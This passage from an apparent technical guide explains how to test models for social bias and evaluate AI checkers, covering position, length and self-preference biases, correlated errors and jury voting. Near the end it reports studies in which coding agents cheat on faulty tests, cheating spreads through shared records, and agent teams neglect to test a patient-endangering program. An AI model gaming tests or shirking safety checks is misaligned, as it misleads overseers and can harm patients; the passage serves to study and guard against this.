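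How often this happens outside such experiments is uncertain. Nature Asia reports that the researchers call the traits they chose simplistic and the mechanism unclear, so it is unknown whether a complex social stereotype would pass on this way. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile in models with downloadable weights. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

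The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% before training.

The word "artifact" may be too strong. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not examine the setting in which the effect is most reliable. Cloud and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. But because the effect depends on prompts, a test that uses a different system prompt from the training data can miss a trait the model has acquired.

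### A test procedure

A developer can check for growing social bias in five steps.

1. Before the first round, set aside human-written test texts for every group of interest, with labels that people have checked. Never use these texts as seeds, examples or a reference for the filter, and never let a later model relabel them.
2. Run the filter on other human-written texts from each group and record how many it accepts. Correct any large difference that the quality of the texts does not explain.
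3. Train a control on human data alone, with the same starting model, number of training steps and settings as the model that receives generated data. Repeat both with several random seeds.
4. After every round, report the accuracy for each group separately, along with the combined gap and a test of general ability. Run the tests with the system prompt from training as well as the one that users will get.
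5. Stop retraining when the results cross a limit chosen before the first round.

The test set needs to be large enough to detect a difference between groups as small as the limit. If a model is about 80% accurate, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 11 percentage points with 100 texts per group and about 3.5 points with 1,000. These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts, so repeated training runs are still necessary to show how much the results vary between runs.

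A reasonable rule might be to stop retraining if the average gap exceeds the control's by more than three points, or if accuracy for any group falls more than five points below its starting value. The first limit would have stopped all four biography runs with generated data after round one. The second limit catches a model that performs more equally across groups only because it is getting worse for all of them. It would also have stopped the human-only control after its fourth round, when overall accuracy had fallen by almost six points.

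An alarm about a single group should be confirmed on new test texts, because in a check of 28 professions at the usual 5% significance level, one or two will seem to have changed in a typical round by chance alone. If the alarm is confirmed, the developer should return to the last model that passed and remove the newest generated batch. It makes sense to change only one thing before each new attempt, such as the filter, the generator's starting model or the balance of groups in each batch, so that the next comparison with the control shows whether that change helped.

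## What AI checkers miss and what they favour

A test for social bias needs labels that people have checked, but people can label only a small part of what a model writes. AI checkers judge much of the rest. They sometimes lack the skill to judge a piece of work and sometimes favour features unrelated to its quality, such as which answer comes first or who supposedly wrote it.

### Five ways to ask for a verdict

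Suppose an insurance company runs an AI checker on model-written summaries of claims. The simplest approach is to ask for a score from 1 to 10. This takes one call per summary and can reveal that all of them are bad. However, some checkers use only a small part of the scale. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models rate sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. Two of the models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion to two neighbouring scores.

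In a pairwise comparison, the checker chooses the better of two summaries. It doesn't need a stable scale, so it can detect smaller differences. But the winner may still be a bad summary, and covering every pair among 100 summaries takes 4,950 comparisons.

A rubric states the criteria, such as that the summary must give the date and amount of the claim. It can be used with scores or choices, and it lets a person see which criterion decided a verdict. A critique lists errors in words. It is the most useful form for fixing a text because someone can check each objection, but asking for errors also encourages the checker to find some.

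The last option is to give the checker a reference answer known to be right, as the K2 Team did for the teacher in its tutoring dialogues. Comparing an answer with a reference is usually much easier than working out the answer. Open-ended work seldom has a reference answer, though, and a checker may reject a correct answer because its form differs from the reference.

### When the checker cannot solve the problem

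Without a reference answer, a checker has to work out at least part of the solution itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on mathematics problems that each model had got wrong. They showed each model its own wrong answer beside another model's correct one and recorded the probability it gave each. The wrong answer received 39% on average, so the checkers did only a little better than guessing. When the wrong answer came from a different model, it still received about 37%. Most of the error therefore came from the difficulty of the problem rather than from who wrote the answer. Some models had failed only 20 or so problems, so the average is more reliable than any single model's figure.

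A model that reviews its own answer may also repeat the reasoning that produced the mistake. In 2023, researchers proposed Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying.

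Models have improved a lot since then, and many now reason at length before they answer, but the extra reasoning doesn't reliably make them better judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) varied how much five recent models reasoned before judging research proposals. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 improved with more reasoning both when choosing between two proposals, where its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and when scoring them one at a time, where it rose from 46% to 58%.

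### Judging research proposals

TASTE is a benchmark for work that has no answer key. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated model-written proposals for new studies, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time before discussion, but the preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion matched 68% of the time. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

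Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 had the highest agreement of any model, at 60%, and the lowest was 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing. The human figure is also uncertain, as a more usual calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones lead to better research.

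Fable 5 made mistakes much more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same research question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. That implies it agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where guessing would have got nine right. This is probably because models favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

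Most models did better when they had the researchers' rubric. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped only some models, and the models often drew crude rules from them, such as that a particular researcher liked certain techniques.

Baig and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability evidently does not predict this kind of judgement well. Before using an AI checker to select research ideas, or anything else that depends on taste, a developer should compare its choices with those of experts on the same kind of work.

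### Correct code that AI reviewers reject

Checkers can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read each program without running it and judged whether it met the written requirement. The researchers asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and, if the model found a fault, a corrected program.

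The table gives the false alarm rates on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks. The figures in brackets are the shares of buggy programs that the model passed.

| Checker | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% (2%) | 59% (0%) | 73% (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% (2%) | 34% (1%) | 36% (1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% (9%) | 23% (7%) | 34% (5%) |
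| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% (17%) | 87% (7%) | 84% (6%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% (7%) | 31% (15%) | 49% (5%) |

The models were instructed to give the verdict first, so writing the explanation could not have led them to reject the code. Merely asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix seems to have made it much stricter. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which a different method, asking a model to analyse the code before giving a verdict, did better than a simple question.

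At these rates, false alarms would overwhelm a reviewer. In a batch of 10,000 programs of which 500 are wrong, GPT-4o would flag about 3,000 when asked only for a verdict, and about 16% of those flags would be correct. With the longest prompt, it would catch about a dozen more wrong programs, but it would flag about 7,450 in total, and fewer than 7% of those flags would be correct.

All five models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better. The benchmarks also define their reference solution as correct, so a reasonable objection to a vaguely worded task counts as a false alarm. But the models' stated reasons suggest that most of the rejections were mistakes. In 48% of the 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that was not in the task.

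An explanation can be misleading even when the verdict is right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, it nearly always described what would go wrong, such as incorrect output. It named the right type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. A programmer who relied on the explanation would often have looked for the wrong fault. (GPT-4o also did the grading here, so these percentages depend on an AI checker too.)

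The remedy is to demand testable evidence. Jin and Chen used the model's own corrected program as that evidence. Their filter ran the original and the correction on the same tests, and it overruled the model's rejection if the original passed and the correction either failed or passed and behaved the same way. Averaged over the five models, the false alarm rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on a second set of tasks. The share of bugs that slipped through usually rose, but by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

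Part of this success comes from the benchmarks' own tests, which the filter used. A developer with tests that good could run them without an AI reviewer. The improvement would probably be smaller for code with few tests. A version of the same idea that takes less work is to require the AI reviewer to give a specific input on which it claims the program fails and to quote the sentence of the requirement that the program supposedly violates. Anyone can then run the program on that input.

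### Position

Swapping two answers is the easiest test for favouritism, because the order should make no difference. In TASTE, swapping the proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities changed most also tended to be the least accurate, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the results of both orders.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, showed 20 models many pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, with each pair in both orders. Their figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same answer both times in about 84% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only about 16%. A checker choosing at random would pick the same answer both times in half of the pairs. Llama's rate was far lower, so it was mostly choosing answers by their position.

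The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and accept only verdicts that stay the same. The remaining pairs can count as ties or go to a person. Averaging the results from the two orders instead cancels out any advantage of coming first, but it hides how often the order changed the verdict. Both methods require twice as many runs as a single comparison per pair.

The test set needs the same precaution. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found a position skew of 0.916 in a set of pairs for judging design, so a checker could apparently have scored about 92% by always choosing the same side. Putting the better item on a random side reduced the skew to about 0.5. Without this step, a developer could easily mistake a checker's position bias for skill at judging design.

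### Length

Checkers also tend to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing, according to earlier research that Yang and colleagues summarise. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three AI judges and 151 people rate how wordy 25 models were. The AI ratings followed length more closely, with a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words per answer, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

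Much of the difference between people and AI judges may be due to noise, so it doesn't show that people look past length and AI judges don't. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 answers, and their ratings of wordiness were noisy enough to keep the correlation with length below about 0.56 even if they cared about nothing else. The ratings also measured wordiness rather than quality, and a checker can notice that an answer is long without preferring it.

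A developer can test whether a checker favours longer answers by padding some good answers with repetition and having the checker compare each padded answer with its original, in both orders. If the checker picks the padded version more often than the original, it is rewarding length. Comparing only answers of similar length removes most of the problem. When that isn't possible, the developer can measure the checker's accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. A checker that does well only where people preferred the longer answer is not fit for choosing between a concise model and a long-winded one.

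### Why self-preference is hard to measure

A strong model that chooses its own answers over a weak model's 90% of the time may be right every time, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to detect self-preference. Many earlier studies used one, and counted how often a model preferred its own answer when that answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues point out that this count still confuses self-preference with poor judgment on hard questions. A model's own answer is worse mostly on questions it finds hard, and on those it often chooses wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

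As a control, they replaced the model's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and measured the vote again. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference. In repeats of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

Self-preference didn't vanish for every model, however. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave 65% of the probability to its own wrong answers, 23 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 did the opposite, giving its own inferior summaries about 20 points less. A developer usually chooses only one model, and these differences don't show in an average over many.

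Yang and colleagues instead compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, and also judged pairs written by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias. In 74% of pairs, it chose its own answer whichever came first, while it chose a given answer by another model in 43% of the pairs that contained none of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, choosing its own in 19% of pairs, compared with 42% for a given answer in pairs that contained none of its own.

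These numbers have two limitations. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, so answers within 0.25 points of each other may not be equal in quality. The comparison with other models' answers also cannot separate self-preference from a general preference for a style. If a checker prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers, it will choose its own answers more often. In pairs by two other models, either answer may have the bullet points, so the preference cancels out. Yang and colleagues' method would then measure this as self-preference, although the checker would treat anyone's bullet points the same way.

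Chae and colleagues removed the influence of writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing text. Each of ten models chose 20 elements from a list of 200 sentences, and all ten then rated the selections without knowing which model had made each one. Seven models gave their own selections higher scores on average. But some models made better selections, which nearly every judge rated highly, and some judges were more generous than others. After the researchers adjusted for these differences and excluded two models that barely used the scale, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale. A second analysis that included all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

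The results conflict less than they seem to. Chae and colleagues show that models have no general tendency to favour their own choices when the wording doesn't reveal which ones are theirs. They don't show what happens with ordinary prose, where a checker may favour its own style. For a developer, it makes little difference whether a checker recognises its own work or just favours the style, because the ranking of models is wrong either way.

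The most useful test is therefore to apply Roytburg and colleagues' control to the developer's own task. The developer gives the checker answers that people or a program have found to be wrong, some from the checker's own model and some from other models, all to the same questions. If the checker passes its own model's wrong answers more often, the developer should use a checker from another family, preferably one not trained on that model's output, because of the risk of preference leakage.

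Where that isn't possible, a more structured question can help. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, but that figure includes a 70% reduction for LongCat-Flash-Chat, and the average for the other three was much smaller. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is a weaker remedy. It sometimes increased the bias in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and Roytburg and colleagues also found inconsistent effects, with more self-preference in Qwen models.

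An AI checker with little self-preference can still be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B had almost none, but when one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51% of the time. Grok-4-Fast also had little bias, and it picked the better answer in 85% of such pairs.

### Labels that name a source

A checker that can't recognise its own work may still score work higher when told that the work is its own. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled some selections as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were true. Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own, and the effect was about the same whether or not the label was true. Compared with their ratings without labels, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to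 work labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller for full research proposals, which the judges rated out of ten. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. An increase of 0.20 points can change which of two proposals ranks higher only if their scores are already close. The effect matters most in self-revision, where the software often labels the draft as the model's own.

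Other labels can have much larger effects. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older models pairs of texts with invented details about their origin, then swapped the details. Swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 moved GPT-4o's choices between factual explanations by 30 percentage points towards the newer date, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 points. A date has some relevance to a factual explanation, which may be outdated, but it is a poor reason to prefer a story. Describing an author as an expert or as educated also shifted verdicts towards that author's text.

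The models' explanations rarely mentioned the labels. GPT-4o's never mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 27B's mentioned them 46% of the time for the factual texts, and its choices still shifted by 37 points. Reading a checker's explanations therefore can't replace swapping the labels and counting how many verdicts change.

The remedy takes very little effort. Before a text reaches the checker, the software should remove the author's name, the model's name, the date and any other detail that shouldn't affect the verdict. In self-revision, it should present the draft without identifying its author. If the date does matter, as it may for medical advice, the developer should specify in the rubric how to use it, and can then repeat the swap test to see whether the date affects the verdict only where the rubric allows.

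## When a second AI checker adds protection

Even a carefully tested checker that can't see names and dates misses some errors. A second checker will catch some of these, and how many depends on its own catch rate and how strongly its errors correlate with the first checker's.

### How many errors get past both

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *p* of the errors. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss *p* × *p*. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss *p*. The correlation *c* between their misses is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and it fixes where the real value lies between the two:

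share missed by both = p² + c · p(1 − p)

In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 answers were wrong and the checker caught 80% of them, leaving 100. Adding a second checker with the same catch rate gives these results:

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Errors left | Caught only by the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 44 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 92 | 8 |
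| 1 | 20% | 100 | 0 |

The second checker catches errors that the first one missed at 1 − *c* times its overall catch rate, where *c* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. If *c* is 0.6, a second checker that catches 80% of all errors catches only 32% of those the first one missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general form for miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

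share missed by both = p₁p₂ + c · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If the second checker catches 90% of errors and the correlation stays at 0.6, 46 errors remain. If it catches 80% but the correlation is halved to 0.3, 44 remain, so making the checker more accurate can help about as much as making it more independent.

A second checker also raises false alarms. Suppose each checker flags 4% of the 9,500 correct answers, and the operator holds back anything that either one flags. The number of good answers held back then rises from 380 to 526 if the false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, and to 745 if they are independent. The worst choice is a second checker that shares many of the first one's misses but not its false alarms. It would catch 32 more errors but hold back 365 more good answers. Rejecting an answer only when both checkers flag it reduces false alarms, but if their misses have a correlation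 of 0.6, it lets through 132 errors, more than the first checker would alone.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

About 1.1% of the answers that pass one checker are wrong. The share falls to 0.2% with two independent checkers, but only to 0.75% with two checkers that have a correlation of 0.6. The operator can't tell these cases apart by how often the checkers agree, and may well mistake higher agreement for better protection. The correlated pair agrees on 96% of the 10,000 answers and the independent pair on 91%.

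*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found this pattern when three models diagnosed students' misunderstandings in mathematics tutoring dialogues. On the same 100 items, the models agreed with one another (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) more than with the human consensus (kappa 0.52 to 0.60).

A model's agreement with itself is no more reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement did help predict whether an answer was right, but less for GPT-4.1 than for its smaller version, which was about as accurate and less consistent. These are older models, and newer ones would get more of the questions right, but repeating a question still doesn't remove systematic error.

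### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 that rated job applicants' résumés. Among the 71 models, when two both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among the 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

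Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone. But shared mistakes distort grading whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models were overrated because the mistakes they shared with the grader were marked correct. Stronger models were underrated because some of their correct answers were marked wrong.

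Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose that, on questions with four options, two models each give the correct option a probability of 80% on average. By chance, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong one about 1.3% of the time, for a total of about 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time,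 their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Judges may therefore favor any model that makes the same mistakes they do, and excluding their own answers doesn't solve the problem.

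They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study can't show why, and all its models date from early 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, two of today's best models may catch fewer errors together than you would expect from their individual scores.

Question difficulty only partly explains why models fail together. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models. They estimated how likely each model was to fail at a given level of difficulty, then counted how often two models failed together beyond what those estimates predicted, giving more weight to joint failures on easy questions. A second test counted how often two models chose the same wrong option beyond what its popularity with the other models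 predicted. Many pairs exceeded chance, including pairs from different companies.

In their data, a judge's approvals were less reliable for models whose failures overlapped more with its own, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.52. Some of this may reflect accuracy alone, since a weaker model fails more often and also gives the judge more wrong answers to approve. The plain correlation is still the more useful number for someone deciding whether to buy a second checker, because an error that both checkers miss does as much damage whether they miss it because it is hard or because they had similar training.

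### Other providers and mixed juries

Choosing a second checker from another company, as is usually advised, helps less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models, on judging whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read most verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

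This is because the *p*₁*p*₂ part of the formula, which made up about half of the joint misses, doesn't depend on the correlation. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so you learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

A jury combines the votes of several models. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and found that panels of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With *k* judges and an average correlation *c*, the panel is worth about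 this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · c)

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise it above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

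Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where people mostly agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. On a separate test, where the judges chose the better of two answers, they were worth two.

The results for juries, or panels of AI judges, are compatible with this. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared their panels with an average judge. A panel can beat an average judge by averaging out its members' quirks, but beating its best member is harder. A jury makes sense for someone who has no labelled items and can't tell which judge is best, but it mostly reduces noise.

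Most adjustments to a panel of AI judges help little. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Kuai and colleagues found that weighting three judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%. When they also gave less weight to judges with shared failures, accuracy rose only to 88.2%.

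With three or more checkers, pairwise correlations are not enough to work out how many errors all of them will miss. Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of 500 errors, and any two of them both miss 4%, as independent checkers would. All three together could still miss anywhere from none to 20 of the errors, depending on how many of the errors missed by one pair are also missed by the third checker. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a pool failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The operator should therefore directly count the errors that every checker misses.

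### Checkers that work differently

A checker with a different design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. On the 84 verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

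Not all of these were clear mistakes, because the human raters often disagreed with each other. The AI judges may also have lacked instructions that the raters received. If so, the remedy is to add the missing rule to the rubric, since any new judge using the old rubric would make the same mistake. Using Jev first and sending only its uncertain cases to a fast, low-priced language model often cut costs by more than half, but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. These results support buying Jev as a substitute much more than as a second check.

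Giving the second checker information the first lacks is a more direct way to change which errors it misses. If an insurance company's two checkers both compare a summary with the claim file, neither can notice that the file itself contains the wrong payment, but a checker with access to the bank record can. A checker with a search tool can find out that a cited court case doesn't exist, while two checkers working from memory may both find it plausible.

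Running code is a different method of checking. On 7.9% of the problems in Chen's coding tasks, every model in the pool failed. No vote could have picked a correct program for those problems, because there was none, but running the programs exposed the failures. However, if one model writes both the program and its tests, it can misread the requirement the same way in both, so someone else should write the tests, or at least check them against the requirement.

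In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. This can add protection when a debater produces something the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program crash. But if both debaters have the same misconception, neither will point out the error. If the judge can only choose among the debaters' answers, Chen's limit also applies to debate, so the result can't be right when all of those answers are wrong. Assigning one debater to attack the answer guarantees an argument, but it also encourages that debater to make up objections.

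### Teams of agents that review each other

Agents can also fail together because each leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

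With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

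Mutual critique did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat was also unreliable.

The best explanation for the sepsis result is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, notice that it endangered patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The AI model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours had to support each finding with a quotation, but it was also told how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its findings. Also, in the news task, the behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

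Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. This helped most models on the sepsis task and worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team. Even then, the team with Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but a team of any models can easily give one agent the job of running the finished product and fixing what goes wrong.

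Agents' errors can also become correlated while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to write code just to pass it. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

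In one of these experiments, a second checker, an AI reviewer, rejected 171 of 172 cheats but didn't stop cheating from spreading. The cheats still appeared in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated too. Warnings from an honest teammate helped much more when the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

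Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens in ordinary work.

The obvious precaution is to keep rejected work out of the shared record. Starting new tasks in a fresh conversation should also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem if the conversation continued. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes, close to the 32% among agents that started with an empty record. Vaid studied agents that produce work, not ones that review it, but having checkers give their verdicts before they see each other's is still prudent.

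### Measuring the correlation before paying

An operator can measure the correlation with a trial on outputs from their own system. The trial needs outputs that people or a reliable program have found to be wrong, and they must include errors that the first checker passed. A collection of errors that the first checker flagged is useless, because it contains none of its misses. Both checkers then judge every output separately, with the settings they would have in real use. The results might look like this for 200 wrong outputs:

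| | Second checker flags | Second checker misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker flags | 147 | 13 | 160 |
| First checker misses | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both checkers miss 27 of 200, or 13.5%. The correlation between their misses is therefore (0.135 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.59. A more direct measure of the added protection is the share of the first checker's misses that the second one catches, which is 13 of 40, or 32.5%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%, so the operator should be wary of choosing between two candidates with similar results.

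The first checker should also judge the same outputs a second time. If its second run catches 10 of its own 40 misses, most of the new checker's apparent benefit comes from repeating the check, and running the old checker twice may be cheaper. The operator should also run both checkers on correct outputs to count the extra false alarms, then read the 27 errors that both missed. If most of them are wrong dates, for example, a short program that compares dates with the source will probably add more protection than another model.

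Finding wrong outputs takes the most work. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but his judges were wrong on about a third of them. In a system where 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 200 errors by random sampling means checking about 4,000 outputs. Planted errors and errors from past complaints take less work to collect, but they tend to be easy to notice, so they may make both checkers look better than they are.

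Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no labels. The operator gives each checker a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test can't prove that a pair of checkers is safe, because without labels, two checkers that accept only the false claim look the same as two that accept only the true one.

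## Estimating the true error rate from a human-checked sample

The share of outputs that checkers flag can differ from the share that are wrong, however many checkers an operator runs. In the earlier example, 5% of the 10,000 answers were wrong, but the checker flagged 7.8%. An operator who knows how often the checker misses wrong outputs and how often it flags correct ones can correct the flag rate with a short calculation. To learn those rates, or to measure the error rate directly, the operator needs people to judge some of the outputs.

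### Correcting the flag rate

Some flags are caught errors and the rest are false alarms, so

flag rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

Solving this for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

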